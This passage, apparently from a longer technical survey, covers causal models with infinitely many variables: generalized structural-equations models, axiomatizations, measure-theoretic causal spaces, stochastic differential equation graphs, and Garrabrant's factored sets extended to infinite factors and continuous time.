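Open sets in this topology correspond to the hypotheses that data can verify, meaning that some sequence of tests keeps its rate of false acceptance below a fixed bound and accepts a true hypothesis with probability tending to 1. A meager set contains no nonempty open set. Ibeling and Icard conclude that even someone who can run every experiment cannot verify any assumption strong enough to license all counterfactual inferences. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues had already proved that the exceptions have measure zero in finite models. Neither statement implies the other in general, since a meager set can have full measure. The topological theorem does not yet cover continuous variables.

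### Replacing equations with outcomes

Continuous time always violates well-foundedness, even when there is a first moment. If a process starts at time 0, its state at time 1 depends on its state at time 1/2, which depends on its state at time 1/4, and so on. Cutting time into steps of length ε avoids the problem, but the modeller must then design approximate equations for each system, choose ε, and check that the conclusions do not depend on the choice.

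Peters and Halpern drop the equations instead. Their generalized structural-equations model, or GSEM, consists of variables, allowed interventions, and a function that takes the exogenous values and an allowed intervention and returns a set of outcomes. Each outcome assigns a value to every endogenous variable. The only requirement is that outcomes agree with the intervention, so if it sets X to 3, X equals 3 in every outcome. There may be one outcome, several, or none. Every structural causal model gives a GSEM whose outcomes are the solutions of the model's equations as modified by the intervention.

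The GSEM for a system of differential equations has one variable for each quantity at each moment. An outcome gives each quantity a path over time. The paths must take the required values whenever someone intervenes, be continuous from the left at all other times, and solve the differential equations on every interval without an intervention. This definition doesn't require computing the state at one moment from the state just before it.

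A further rule deals with interventions that last for some time. Suppose dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x, and someone holds x at 0 from time 0 to time 1. No part of that interval is free of interventions, so y could follow any left-continuous path under the definition. Peters and Halpern therefore drop only the equation for x and keep the one for y, so y stays at its initial value.

Their main example is an electrical circuit in which the charge on a capacitor at time t is 4 − 4 cos(t/2), and the capacitor breaks if the charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, it breaks shortly after time 4. Setting the charge to 0 at time 4 only delays the failure, because current is still flowing and later raises the charge above 9. Setting the current to 0 at time 4 prevents the failure, because the charge is about 5.66 at that point and then swings between that value and 2.34.

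Each intervention in this example has a unique outcome because the differential equations have a unique solution from any starting point. But dx/dt = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0, for example, has both x = 0 and x = t² as solutions. A standard theorem guarantees a unique solution if the right-hand side is Lipschitz in x, just as well-foundedness guarantees one for discrete chains.

GSEMs can also describe hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. In one example, a room cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time while the heater is off and warms by 0.5 degrees while it is on. The heater may switch on below 19 degrees and must be on below 18. The model allows several outcomes because the heater may switch on at different moments.

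Even with finitely many variables, GSEMs can express more than structural causal models when only some interventions are allowed. In a shell game, Suzy turns over one of two shells and the house turns over the other. The shells end up in the same state whichever she picks, but she wins a dollar only if she picked the right one. No equation can compute her winnings from the final state of the shells, so a structural causal model needs an extra variable for her choice. A GSEM can assign different winnings to the two interventions without that variable.

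GSEMs give up the causal graph in exchange for this generality. A GSEM has no equations from which to read off a variable's parents, so we can't apply d-separation or the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's three rules for using a graph to relate the effects of interventions to observed probabilities.

Definitions of actual causation, which specify when one particular event caused another, use only a model's outcomes, so they carry over to GSEMs. But Halpern's definition requires a cause to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also qualify, and this creates a problem when there are infinitely many variables. Suppose the heater stays off while the room cools from 20 degrees to 18 at time 20. The room would have been warmer at that time if the heater had been on during any earlier interval. Every interval contains a shorter one that would also have made a difference, so under this definition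 the heater's being off during an interval is never a cause. This problem can't arise in finite models, because a finite set of variables that makes a difference always has a minimal subset that does.

In the heater model, the heater's state at a single instant can be a cause, because switching the heater on at one instant may leave it on for a while. If the model does not allow interventions at single instants, the heater's state is not a cause. Peters and Halpern leave open how to define actual causes for infinitely many variables in general.

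### Axioms for infinite models

In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2022) work out which rules of reasoning are valid for GSEMs. Their formal language has statements of the form "after setting Y to y, φ holds", where φ combines finitely many claims such as X = x using "and", "or" and "not". A model's signature is its list of variables, possible values and allowed interventions.

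For finite signatures, the first three axioms in the table and the ordinary rules of logic are together sound and complete, meaning they prove exactly the statements that are true in every GSEM. The next three axioms describe properties that only some GSEMs have, and the last two belong to Halpern's earlier system for structural causal models.

| Axiom | Content | With an infinite signature |
|---|---|---|
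| Functionality | X does not have two values at once | Unchanged |
| Definiteness | X has one of its possible values | Not expressible if X has infinitely many values |
| Effectiveness | After someone sets X to x, X equals x | Unchanged |
| Composition | If Y = y in some outcome, also setting Y to y keeps that outcome possible | Covers finitely many extra variables at a time |
| Acyclicity | Some ordering exists in which setting a later variable never affects earlier ones | Needs a version that covers finitely many variables and values at a time |
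| Unique outcomes | Each intervention has exactly one outcome | Unchanged |
| Reversibility | Two variables that each take a given value when the other is set can take both values together | Dropped, because it mentions every variable |
| Uniqueness for one variable | Setting all variables but one determines the last | Dropped, for a similar reason |

Definiteness is the basic axiom that the language can't express when a variable has infinitely many possible values. For a variable X with three possible values, the axiom is "X = 1 or X = 2 or X = 3". If X can be any natural number, the axiom would have to list infinitely many values, but the language allows only finite statements.

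Halpern and Peters replace the axiom with a rule of inference. The rule lets us conclude that a claim ψ is false after some intervention if we can prove that ψ rules out every value of X that appears in the relevant formulas, and one value that does not. One such value is enough because the language can express only whether X equals a given value, so the formulas cannot distinguish between values that do not appear in them. The rule would be unsound if the language could also compare sizes. For example, the claim X > 2 rules out 2, which appears in the claim, and 1, which does not, but it is true when X = 3.

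With this rule, the system is sound and complete for all GSEMs if the language names only countably many variables, values and interventions. Adding the axioms for composition, acyclicity or unique outcomes gives a complete system for the models with the corresponding property. Halpern and Peters expect the results to hold for uncountable languages too, but have not proved this.

The completeness proof has to change because logical compactness fails. The statements "some outcome exists", "X is not 1", "X is not 2" and so on through all the natural numbers cannot all be true, but any finite number of them can be true together if X is a large enough number. The finite proof builds a model from a consistent set of statements that is as large as possible. The infinite proof must use only sets in which each named variable can take some named value.

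If each intervention has finitely many outcomes, two models that satisfy the same statements in the language also have the same outcomes, but this fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, suppose one model's outcomes are all sequences of 0s and 1s with finitely many 0s, and the other's are all those with finitely many 1s. The models have no outcomes in common, but they satisfy the same statements, because each statement mentions only finitely many variables and both models allow every combination of values for those variables.

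### Probability spaces with interventions

GSEMs are deterministic unless one adds a distribution over the exogenous variables. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a probability space and adds the effects of interventions to it.

Their construction, a causal space, has an index set T, which can be a finite list of variables or every moment in an interval of time. An outcome ω gives a value to each index, and P is the probability distribution over outcomes when nobody intervenes. Each subset S of T has a causal kernel K_S, where K_S(ω, A) is the probability of the event A after someone forces the variables in S to take their values in ω. For each ω, K_S(ω, ·) must be a probability distribution over outcomes, and for each A, K_S(·, A) must be a measurable function of the forced values.

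The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

1. K_∅(ω, A) = P(A). Forcing nothing changes nothing.
2. If the event A concerns only the variables in S, then K_S(ω, A and B) = K_S(ω, B) when ω is in A, and 0 when it is not. The forced variables therefore have the values that someone gave them.

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) gives an example about travel insurance. Among travellers who choose not to buy it, about 1.3% pay 1,000 francs for an accident. If someone forces a traveller to go without insurance, the probability of paying is 1.5%. The first number comes from conditioning P, but the second comes from a kernel, and P does not determine it.

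Because the kernels are specified separately, setting a continuous variable to an exact value also has a well-defined effect, and this does not require conditioning on an event of probability zero.

Park and colleagues illustrate continuous time with Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0 and whose change over any interval of length h is normal with variance h, independently of earlier changes. If someone sets the path to 0 at time 1, the past is unaffected, so the value at time 1/2 still has variance 1/2. The path jumps to 0 at time 1 and continues from there as a new Brownian motion. If we instead observe that the path is at 0 at time 1, we learn something about the past, and the variance at time 1/2 falls to 1/4.

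The same example shows why graphs with one node per moment do not work. The value at time 1 depends on the value at time 0.9 only through the value at 0.95, on the value at 0.95 only through the value at 0.99, and so on. No earlier value affects the value at time 1 directly, so its node has no parents. Scott Garrabrant hopes that factored sets, which also do not use graphs, can describe continuous time.

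The axioms are weak because, although n variables give 2^n kernels, no axiom relates the kernel for forcing X alone to the kernel for forcing X and Y together. That freedom makes cyclic effects easy to represent, but observations alone then give no information about the effects of interventions. Park and colleagues concede that existing frameworks are easier to interpret and better at expressing the assumptions that causal inference needs, and they leave a full treatment of counterfactuals to future work. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) adds some of the missing structure, including a product that combines two causal spaces so that neither affects the other.

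Continuous time raises another difficulty because, in the standard construction of a space with one coordinate for each moment, an event can depend on only countably many coordinates. "The path is continuous" is not an event in this space, since changing the path at a single moment outside those countably many could make it discontinuous.

### Graphs whose nodes are whole paths

*Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) avoids this difficulty and recovers the graph by treating the whole path of a process as the value of one variable. A system of three interacting processes then has three nodes, however many moments there are. The paths are functions on an interval [0, T] that are right-continuous with left limits, which allows them to jump. With a suitable topology, these functions form a standard Borel space, so conditional distributions exist.

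Processes often influence each other in both directions, so the graph can have cycles. A cyclic model of processes, like a finite cyclic model, may have no solution or several. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) gives conditions under which the graph is still informative. A stochastic differential equation typically has the form dX = μ(X) dt + σ dZ, where μ is the average rate of change and Z is noise, such as Brownian motion.

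Their general setting has finitely many processes, a finite time horizon and mutually independent exogenous processes. Each endogenous process is the sum of a direct function of other processes and an integral. The integrand can depend on any process, but the integrator (Z in the example above) can depend only on exogenous ones, because an intervention may set an endogenous process to any path in the space, and some of those paths are too irregular to integrate against.

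The central requirement is essential unique solvability. A given group of processes must have a solution that depends only on the past and present of its inputs, and this solution must be unique with probability one for each random input. The exceptional null set can differ between inputs. The 2024 paper assumed the stronger property that a single null set works for all inputs, and the 2026 paper corrects this.

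Every group of processes is solvable in this sense if two conditions hold for each strongly connected component, meaning a maximal group in which one can follow arrows from any process to any other. First, processes in the same component influence each other only through the integral. Second, each integrand is Lipschitz in the processes of its own component and grows at most linearly with them. The growth condition rules out explosions, such as that of dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1, whose solution 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at time 1.

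If every strongly connected component is solvable, the system satisfies a Markov property based on σ-separation, a stricter version of d-separation for graphs with cycles. Under σ-separation, conditioning on the middle node of a chain or fork blocks a path only if an arrow on the path leads from that node to a different component. The two criteria agree for acyclic graphs. Cyclic graphs need the stricter one in general, because d-separated variables can be dependent, as Peter Spirtes found in nonlinear cyclic models with Gaussian noise.

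Ordinary d-separation is enough for a narrower class of systems, even if they contain cycles. The noise must consist of independent Brownian motions, one per process, which enter the equations through a constant invertible matrix. The initial values must have finite variance and be independent of each other and of the noise. The drift μ may depend only on the time and the current state, must vary continuously with time along the paths, and must satisfy the Lipschitz and linear-growth conditions.

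Boeken and Mooij apply this to the repressilator, a synthetic genetic circuit in *E. coli*. Three genes, lacI, tetR and cI, form a loop. Each produces messenger RNA, which produces a protein that suppresses the next gene. The tetR protein also suppresses a fourth gene, GFP, outside the loop. σ-separation implies that, given the whole path of the tetR protein, the GFP messenger RNA is independent of everything else in the loop. It implies no such independence between two members of the loop, because they all belong to one component. The model has additive Brownian noise and satisfies the narrower conditions, so d-separation also applies. It implies, for example, that the messenger RNAs of lacI and tetR are independent given the paths of both their proteins.

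Boeken and Mooij also prove the three rules of the do-calculus for essentially uniquely solvable systems, with σ-separation in place of d-separation. An intervention here fixes the entire trajectory of a process, as when a researcher disables lacI and holds its messenger RNA at zero. The rules imply that if no directed path leads from one process to another, the first has no causal effect on the second.

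A node that covers the whole interval can't show how the past of one process affects the future of another. The 2026 paper therefore also splits each process into its paths over separate intervals, and both Markov properties and the do-calculus still hold. The same method applies to data recorded only at certain times, although independences can disappear in such data. If X affects Z only through Y, X and Z may be independent given the full path of Y. But readings of Y once a second leave out its values in between, so X can still help to predict Z.

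These theorems assume that the graph is known. Standard discovery algorithms can recover parts of it if they have correct information about every conditional independence between paths, as Boeken and Mooij assume. With real data, getting this information would require a test that conditions on an entire path. No conditional independence test has useful power in general, even when it conditions on a single continuous number, so discovery in continuous time needs further assumptions about how strongly fine detail in one path can affect another.

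## Factored sets with infinitely many values or factors

Researchers have to choose a causal graph's variables before they can draw it. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that when researchers infer causes from statistics, their conclusions depend heavily on this choice. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason about the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts from a set of outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it. Many of these variables are functions of each other, which Pearl's methods for inferring graphs handle badly. A factored set replaces the graph with a way of writing the set of outcomes as a product.

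Garrabrant proved the main theorem about factored sets for finite sets. The theorem extends to continuous variables and infinitely many factors, but only if we fix in advance which events have probability zero.

### Two bits and their XOR

A variable sorts a set of outcomes into groups, one for each of its values. A factorization is a set of non-constant variables such that choosing a value for each of them always leaves exactly one outcome. For example, the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be factored into the first and second bits, or into the first bit and the XOR, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A factored set is a set of outcomes together with one factorization, whose variables are its factors.

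Suppose the factors are the two bits. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value:

| Variable | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | First bit |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Second bit |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both bits |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Empty |

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. The two bits are orthogonal to each other, but neither is orthogonal to the XOR. Histories also give an order in time. X is before Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history. Both bits are before the XOR, as we would expect if a process set the bits and then computed their XOR. If we chose the first bit and the XOR as factors, the second bit would come last.

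Conditioning on the XOR being 0 leaves only the outcomes 00 and 11. Either bit alone then determines the first bit, so there is no single smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant therefore adds a product condition, which requires that combining the values of the factors in the history from one remaining outcome with the values of all other factors from another always gives a remaining outcome. Neither bit alone meets this condition, because taking the first bit from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, whose XOR is 1. Each bit's history given that the XOR is 0 therefore contains both bits, so the bits are not orthogonal, which is correct because they are equal.

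A set of outcomes that meets the product condition is a rectangle, meaning that every combination of values still possible for one group of factors can occur with every combination still possible for the others.

The fundamental theorem connects histories to probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every product distribution, meaning one that makes the factors independent.

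The theorem requires independence in every distribution that makes the factors independent, because independence in just one of them can depend on its exact probabilities. If the second bit is fair, the XOR is 0 with probability 1/2 whatever the first bit is, so the XOR and the first bit are independent. But if the second bit is 0 with probability 0.6, the XOR is 0 with probability 0.6 when the first bit is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1. *Factored space models* (2024) uses the term "structural independence" for independence that comes from the process that generated the distribution.

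Independence that arises by coincidence, as with fair bits, remains a problem for the framework. When all four outcomes of two bits are equally likely, the first bit is independent of the second bit and of their XOR, but not of the two together, since they determine it. Orthogonality can't behave this way. The history of a pair is the union of the two histories, so a variable orthogonal to each member of the pair is also orthogonal to the pair. Garrabrant concedes that factored sets have no reasonable way to treat the uniform distribution on four elements.

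### Where the proof uses finiteness

The original proof represents events as polynomials. For two bits, let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that the first bit is 0 or 1, and b₀ and b₁ the same probabilities for the second. An event's polynomial has one term for each outcome in the event, and each term is a product of one variable per factor. "The first bit is 0" gives a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁), the product of a polynomial in the first bit's variables and a polynomial in the second's. "The XOR is 0" gives a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which can't be written as such a product because the event requires the two bits to be equal.

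For finite variables, X and Y are independent given Z if the following equation holds for all values x, y and z:

P(x and z) P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) P(z)

If the independence equation holds under every product distribution, its two sides are the same polynomial. Polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible ones, so both sides have the same irreducible parts, and comparing these shows that the histories of X and Y given z share no factor. For the first bit and the XOR, with no conditioning, the two sides differ by a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₁ − b₀). This difference is zero when the second bit is fair, but it is not the zero polynomial, so the variables are not orthogonal.

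The proof needs finitely many factors for the history to exist. Garrabrant shows that if two sets of factors each determine a variable and meet the product condition, so does their intersection. The history is the intersection of all such sets, and if there are finitely many factors, it can be reached by intersecting two sets at a time. The proof also needs finitely many outcomes, because an event with infinitely many outcomes would give an infinite sum instead of a polynomial.

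If there are finitely many factors but some have infinitely many values, histories still exist and only the polynomials are unavailable. Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the theorem holds in this case, and expected it to fail when there are infinitely many factors.

### Infinitely many coin tosses

Two examples show what goes wrong with infinitely many factors. Both use the set S of all subsets of the natural numbers, with one factor for each number n:

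b_n = {{s ∈ S : n ∈ s}, {s ∈ S : n ∉ s}}

We can think of a subset s as an infinite sequence of coin tosses in which toss n is heads if n is in s. Each factor is then the result of one toss.

In the first example, X = {{∅}, S∖{∅}} and Y = {{ℕ}, S∖{ℕ}}. X separates the all-tails sequence from every other sequence, and Y does the same for the all-heads sequence. Changing any one toss in the all-tails sequence moves it to the other part of X, so X's history contains every factor. The same is true of Y with the all-heads sequence, so X and Y are not orthogonal.

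But X and Y are independent under every product distribution. If toss n is heads with probability p_n, the probability of all heads times the probability of all tails is the infinite product of p_n(1 − p_n). Each term is at most 1/4, so the product is zero, and at least one of the two events has probability zero. An event of probability zero is independent of every event. The fundamental theorem therefore fails under the original definitions. With finitely many tosses, both events have positive probability whenever every p_n is strictly between 0 and 1, so the problem does not arise.

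In the second example, Z = {{s ∈ S : |s| < ∞}, {s ∈ S : |s| = ∞}}, which separates sequences with finitely many heads from those with infinitely many. Changing any one toss never changes Z, so the other tosses determine it. Since we can leave out any toss in this way, the intersection of all the sets of factors that determine Z is empty. An empty set of factors can determine only a constant, and Z is not constant, so there is no smallest set of factors that determines Z.

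We could define the history as this intersection anyway. Z would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, whereas in the finite theory only constants are orthogonal to themselves. Garrabrant suggests that this may be a good feature because it fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law. Under that law, an event that depends on a sequence of independent variables has probability 0 or 1 if changing finitely many of them never affects whether it occurs. For example, the number of heads is infinite with probability 1 if every coin is fair, and finite with probability 1 if toss n is heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, because the expected number of heads is then 1. By the law, Z is constant with probability 1 under any product distribution, so it is independent of itself.

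Garrabrant considers two other definitions. The first makes X and Y orthogonal if one set of factors determines X and a disjoint set determines Y. The second makes them orthogonal if the factors can be merged into finitely many blocks so that X and Y are orthogonal when each block is treated as a single factor. Garrabrant preferred the second definition, conjecturing that only it would preserve the usual rules for combining independences. Under both definitions, Z is not orthogonal to itself, because any set of factors that determines Z leaves out only finitely many tosses, and two such sets always overlap. Both definitions therefore disagree with probability in the second example as well as the first.

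### Countable sets and compact spaces

Daniel Filan extended all of the finite results to countable sets of outcomes, and Alex Turner contributed parts of the proof. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, because a product of infinitely many factors with at least two values each is uncountable. Each term in an event's sum therefore still has finitely many variables, and power series can replace polynomials.

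Another argument avoids series and works for finitely many factors of any size. Suppose the equation for independence holds under every product distribution. Some of these distributions allow only finitely many values of each factor, so the finite theorem applies to them. For each finite selection of values, the theorem gives a split of the factors into two groups, where one group determines X given z, the other determines Y given z, and the remaining outcomes form a rectangle. Adding more values can rule out splits but never creates new ones. Since finitely many factors have finitely many splits, at least one split works for every selection, and so for the whole set.

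This result gives little information when Z is continuous, because the equation for independence then becomes 0 = 0.

To allow countably many factors, we can restrict the variables instead. Suppose the set of outcomes is a compact metric space, such as the interval [0, 1] or the set of infinite sequences of coin flips. We then allow only variables that are continuous functions of the outcome, and condition only on closed sets.

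Histories exist under these restrictions because the outcomes that give a continuous variable a particular value form a closed set. The second coin example shows how the argument fails without continuity. Replacing the first n tosses of the all-tails sequence with heads gives a sequence with finitely many heads for every n, but as n grows these sequences converge to all heads, which has infinitely many. A continuous variable that has the same value on all these sequences must also have that value at their limit.

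The restriction excludes many ordinary variables. On coin sequences, a continuous yes-or-no variable can depend on only finitely many tosses, which rules out X, Y and Z in the two examples. On [0, 1], the only continuous yes-or-no variables are constants, which rules out a variable for whether a temperature is above 0.5.

Orthogonality still implies the equation for independence in this setting, but the converse fails. One counterexample uses a continuous variable that gives every coin sequence a different value, except that all heads and all tails share one. Given that shared value, the first toss determines all the others, so the first two tosses each have a history that contains every factor, and they are not orthogonal. But under any product distribution, at least one of the two sequences has probability zero. The equation therefore holds, because either the shared value has probability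 zero or the first two tosses are constant given it.

### Fixing the null events

Mayer proves both directions of the theorem for any number of factors, including uncountably many, and for all measurable variables that the factors determine. But the theorem now covers only product distributions that have the same null events as a reference distribution, chosen in advance, under which the factors are independent.

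Mayer also redefines the history of X given Z, as the smallest set of factors, ignoring null events, that meets two requirements. First, the factors in the set, together with Z, must determine X except on a null event. Second, they must be independent of all other factors given Z. This second requirement replaces the rectangle condition, and checking it under one distribution is enough, because it then holds under all the others with the same null events.

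A history can depend on the value of Z. Suppose a switch determines which of two independent signals goes to the left speaker, and the other goes to the right. Given the switch's position, each speaker's history contains the signal it receives. The position determines which signal that is, but the two histories never overlap, so the speakers are structurally independent given the switch. When Z is continuous, Mayer chooses the sets for all its values at once, as is done with conditional distributions.

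This definition resolves both coin examples. If the reference distribution makes every coin fair, all heads and all tails are both null events. X and Y are then constant apart from null events, so both histories are empty. If toss n instead lands heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, all tails has a probability of about 0.29. X's history then contains every factor, but all heads is still a null event, so Y's history is empty. The histories are disjoint in both cases. Z, which indicates whether the number of heads is finite, has an empty history under every reference distribution, in agreement with the zero–one law.

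The choice of reference distribution can therefore change which variables are orthogonal. For example, X is orthogonal to itself if the reference coins are fair, but not if toss n is heads with probability 1/2ⁿ. This can't happen in the finite case, where one can choose a reference distribution that gives every outcome positive probability. Every other distribution then assigns probability zero to all of the reference's null events, so the theorem covers it.

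With infinitely many factors, the distributions that have the same null events as a reference distribution can be a narrow class. Suppose each factor is a coin flip. The long-run fraction of heads is 0.5 with probability one if every coin is fair, and 0.51 with probability one if every coin lands heads with probability 0.51. Each distribution therefore assigns probability zero to an event that has probability one under the other. Mayer uses a criterion that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, which shows that coins with probabilities p_n have the same null events as fair coins only if the sum of (p_n − 1/2)² is finite. Deviations of 1/n from a half are small enough when n is large, but deviations of 1/√n are not. If there are uncountably many factors, two product distributions with the same null events can differ on only countably many of them.

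A theorem that uses fair coins as its reference distribution does not apply to someone who thinks every coin might have the same small bias. They would need a different reference distribution for each possible bias.

### A rectangle without independence

In the finite theory, the rectangle condition lets us find histories without using probabilities. If the remaining outcomes form a rectangle, each outcome's probability is the product of two numbers, one for each group of factors, so the two groups are independent. Mayer shows that this argument fails for continuous variables, even with only two factors.

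Each factor in Mayer's counterexample is a uniform random point on one of two copies of [0, 1], and each copy has probability 1/2. A pair of points therefore lies in one of four unit squares. The variable Z groups together four outcomes, one from each square:

| | Second factor in copy 1 | Second factor in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor in copy 1 | (a, b) | (a, b + αa) |
| First factor in copy 2 | (a + βb, b) | (a + βb, b + αa) |

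Here α and β are constants between 0 and 1. Z equals (a, b) on all four outcomes, and any outcome outside such a group has a value of Z that no other outcome shares.

Let α = β = 1/4, and suppose Z = (0.4, 0.2). The first factor is then either 0.4 in copy 1 or 0.45 in copy 2. The second is either 0.2 in copy 1 or 0.3 in copy 2. All four combinations are possible, so they form a rectangle. Under the finite theory, the two factors would therefore be independent given Z.

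We can find the actual probabilities by looking at all the outcomes for which Z lies in a small square around (0.4, 0.2). In the first of the four unit squares, these outcomes form a square of the same size. In each of two others, they form a parallelogram with the same area, because sliding a square's rows or columns does not change its area. In the last, the map from (a, b) to (a + b/4, b + a/4) multiplies areas by 1 − 1/16 = 15/16. The areas are in the ratio 16 : 16 : 16 : 15, so the four outcomes have conditional probabilities 16/63, 16/63, 16/63 and 15/63.

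Each factor is therefore in copy 1 with probability 32/63. If the factors were independent given Z, both would be in copy 1 with probability (32/63)², or about 0.258. The actual probability is 16/63, or about 0.254, so the factors are dependent given Z. The same calculation works for any α and β between 0 and 1, with αβ in place of 1/16.

This example also shows that orthogonality under the compact-space definitions does not imply conditional independence when Z is continuous. The two factors and Z are all continuous, and the points where Z takes any given value form a rectangle, so the factors are orthogonal given Z. The equation for independence holds because each value of Z has probability zero, but the factors are dependent under the conditional probabilities given Z.

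The finite theory gives the right answer if we approximate Z by rounding it to the nearest cell of a grid. Each cell then corresponds to one square, two parallelograms and a diamond, which do not form a rectangle, so the factors are dependent. The rectangle appears only when we use exact values of Z, which do not preserve the information about areas.

Mayer conjectures that a limit of finite approximations can replace the rectangle condition. On a Polish space, a set of factors would be independent of the others given Z exactly when some sequence of finite approximations, each satisfying the rectangle condition, converges to Z. Part of the problem is to find a suitable notion of convergence, which may depend only on which events are null.

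The same example shows why the theory needs a reference distribution. The distribution that gives probability 1/4 to each outcome in one group of four is a product distribution, and under it the first factor's history given Z contains only the first factor. This holds for every group, so a single history that worked for all product distributions would have to contain only the first factor for every grouped outcome. Under the uniform distribution, however, the history contains both factors for almost all of these outcomes.

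Mayer suggests defining the history on events instead of individual outcomes, and conjectures that such a history exists and satisfies the fundamental theorem for all product distributions at once. The current history would then relate to it somewhat as a density relates to a probability distribution.

### Inferring order from real-valued data

We can use factored sets to infer which of two variables comes first. Suppose a sensor's reading is the true temperature plus an error that is independent of the temperature. We observe both the temperature and the reading. They are dependent, so we can't determine the direction of the arrow between them from d-separation alone.

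The error equals the reading minus the temperature, so the temperature equals the reading minus the error. The temperature's history is therefore contained in the combined histories of the reading and the error. If the temperature and the error are structurally independent, their histories do not overlap, so the temperature's history is contained in the reading's, which means the temperature comes before the reading.

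Mayer proves a general form of this argument for any two variables with a measurable, invertible operation, such as XOR for two bits or addition for two real numbers. In a structural causal model where the exogenous variables are independent and each affects its own endogenous variable, the conclusion is that the earlier variable is an ancestor of the later one.

The argument needs structural independence, but data can only show independence under one distribution. Suppose the temperature and the error are independent normal variables with variance 1. The reading is then independent of the temperature minus half the reading, because their covariance is 1 − 2/2 = 0 and they are jointly normal. If we treated this independence as structural, the same argument would put the reading before the temperature. Mayer rules out such cases by assuming that the distribution is in general position, which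 plays the same role as faithfulness in causal graphs.

For larger problems, Garrabrant starts from a list of which variables are independent and which are not, and looks for time orderings that hold in every factored set consistent with that list. The factored set may have more outcomes than the observed set. This matters because the number of outcomes in a finite factored set is the product of the number of values each factor has. A set of 12 outcomes has 13,638,241 factorizations, while a set of 13 has only one because 13 is prime.

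But the search then has no size limit, even when the observed set is finite. Garrabrant leaves open whether an algorithm can always decide if a time ordering follows from a given list. If there were a known bound on the size of the factored sets it needs to consider, an algorithm could decide by checking all of them up to that bound.

Garrabrant also suggests inferring time by counting parameters when there are no independences. A product distribution on n binary factors has n free parameters, while a distribution on m observed outcomes has m − 1. If m − 1 is greater than n, most distributions can't come from that model, so the data can be evidence against it. This method depends on the factors having finitely many values. A single continuous factor can have infinitely many free parameters, and it can generate any distribution on a finite observed set.

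According to Mayer, *Factored space models* also builds a factored set from any directed acyclic graph, so that d-separation between the graph's nodes is equivalent to structural independence and inclusion of histories corresponds to ancestry. Structural independence also applies to variables that are not nodes, such as the sensor error in the example above.

### Agents with infinitely many observations

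Garrabrant uses factored sets to define what it means for an agent to observe something. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if A is orthogonal to E, and A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen. The agent can then choose as if E happens, because its choice makes no difference to W otherwise.

For an observation with several possible values, the definition splits the choice into one part for each value. Suppose an agent sees whether it is raining and decides whether to take an umbrella. Its policy consists of a choice for rain and a choice for sun. The choice for rain must be orthogonal to W given sun, and the choice for sun must be orthogonal to W given rain. Both conditions can hold if these choices and the weather are separate factors.

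Garrabrant states the definition for n possible observations. If the observation is a real number and the agent makes an independent choice for each possible value, there are uncountably many factors. An event in such a product can depend on only countably many factors, as in the standard construction of continuous-time processes. But the agent's action depends on its choice for whichever value it observes, which could be any of the possible values. "The agent takes the umbrella" is therefore not an event and has no probability.

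We could restrict the agent to measurable policies and make the whole policy a single factor. The action would then have a probability, but every part of the policy would have the same history. The choice for one reading would no longer be orthogonal to W given the other readings, so the agent would not count as observing anything that affects its choice. The definition needs another way to separate a policy's parts when there are uncountably many.

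### Continuous time

Garrabrant hopes that factored sets can handle continuous time, where a moment has no immediate predecessor and so no parents in a graph. Factored sets define temporal order by the inclusion of histories, which resembles ancestry and doesn't require an immediate predecessor.

Mayer's theorem allows enough factors for this, but independent factors do not fit even simple continuous processes. For a random walk in discrete time, each step can be a factor. The history of the position after ten steps consists of those ten factors, and steps at different times are orthogonal. For Brownian motion, we would want the changes over separate intervals to be orthogonal, since they are independent.

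No choice of independent factors can achieve this. If changes before and after any given time are orthogonal, no factor can affect changes on both sides of that time, so each factor could affect the path only at a single instant. But Brownian paths are continuous, so the changes before and after an instant already determine the whole path. The path's history would therefore contain no factors.

We can still build Brownian motion from countably many independent normal variables, but the order given by the histories does not match the order in time. In Paul Lévy's construction, the value at time 1 is a standard normal variable N₁, and the value at time 1/2 is (N₁ + N₂)/2, where N₂ is another standard normal variable. Further variables fill in the path at finer and finer scales. The history of the value at time 1 contains only N₁, while the history of the value at time 1/2 contains N₁ and N₂,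 so the histories place the value at time 1 before the value at time 1/2. The changes over the two halves of the interval are (N₁ + N₂)/2 and (N₁ − N₂)/2. They are independent only because N₁ and N₂ are normal with the same variance, so they are not structurally independent.

One response is to drop the requirement that the factors are independent. Mayer proposes letting factors depend on some of the earlier ones, as in a Markov process, where the future depends on the past only through the present state. In discrete time, we can change how each state depends on the previous one without affecting the other steps. Mayer thinks the theory very likely extends to this case, because the proofs seem to use only properties that still hold.

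In continuous time, the steps are no longer separate, because the change from time t to a later time s is made up of changes over all the shorter intervals in between. If we give some combinations of the states at t and s more weight than before, the two states become dependent even given the states between them, so the process is no longer Markov. Mayer leaves open how to extend the theory to continuous-time Markov processes.

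## Fixed points, games and agents that reason about themselves

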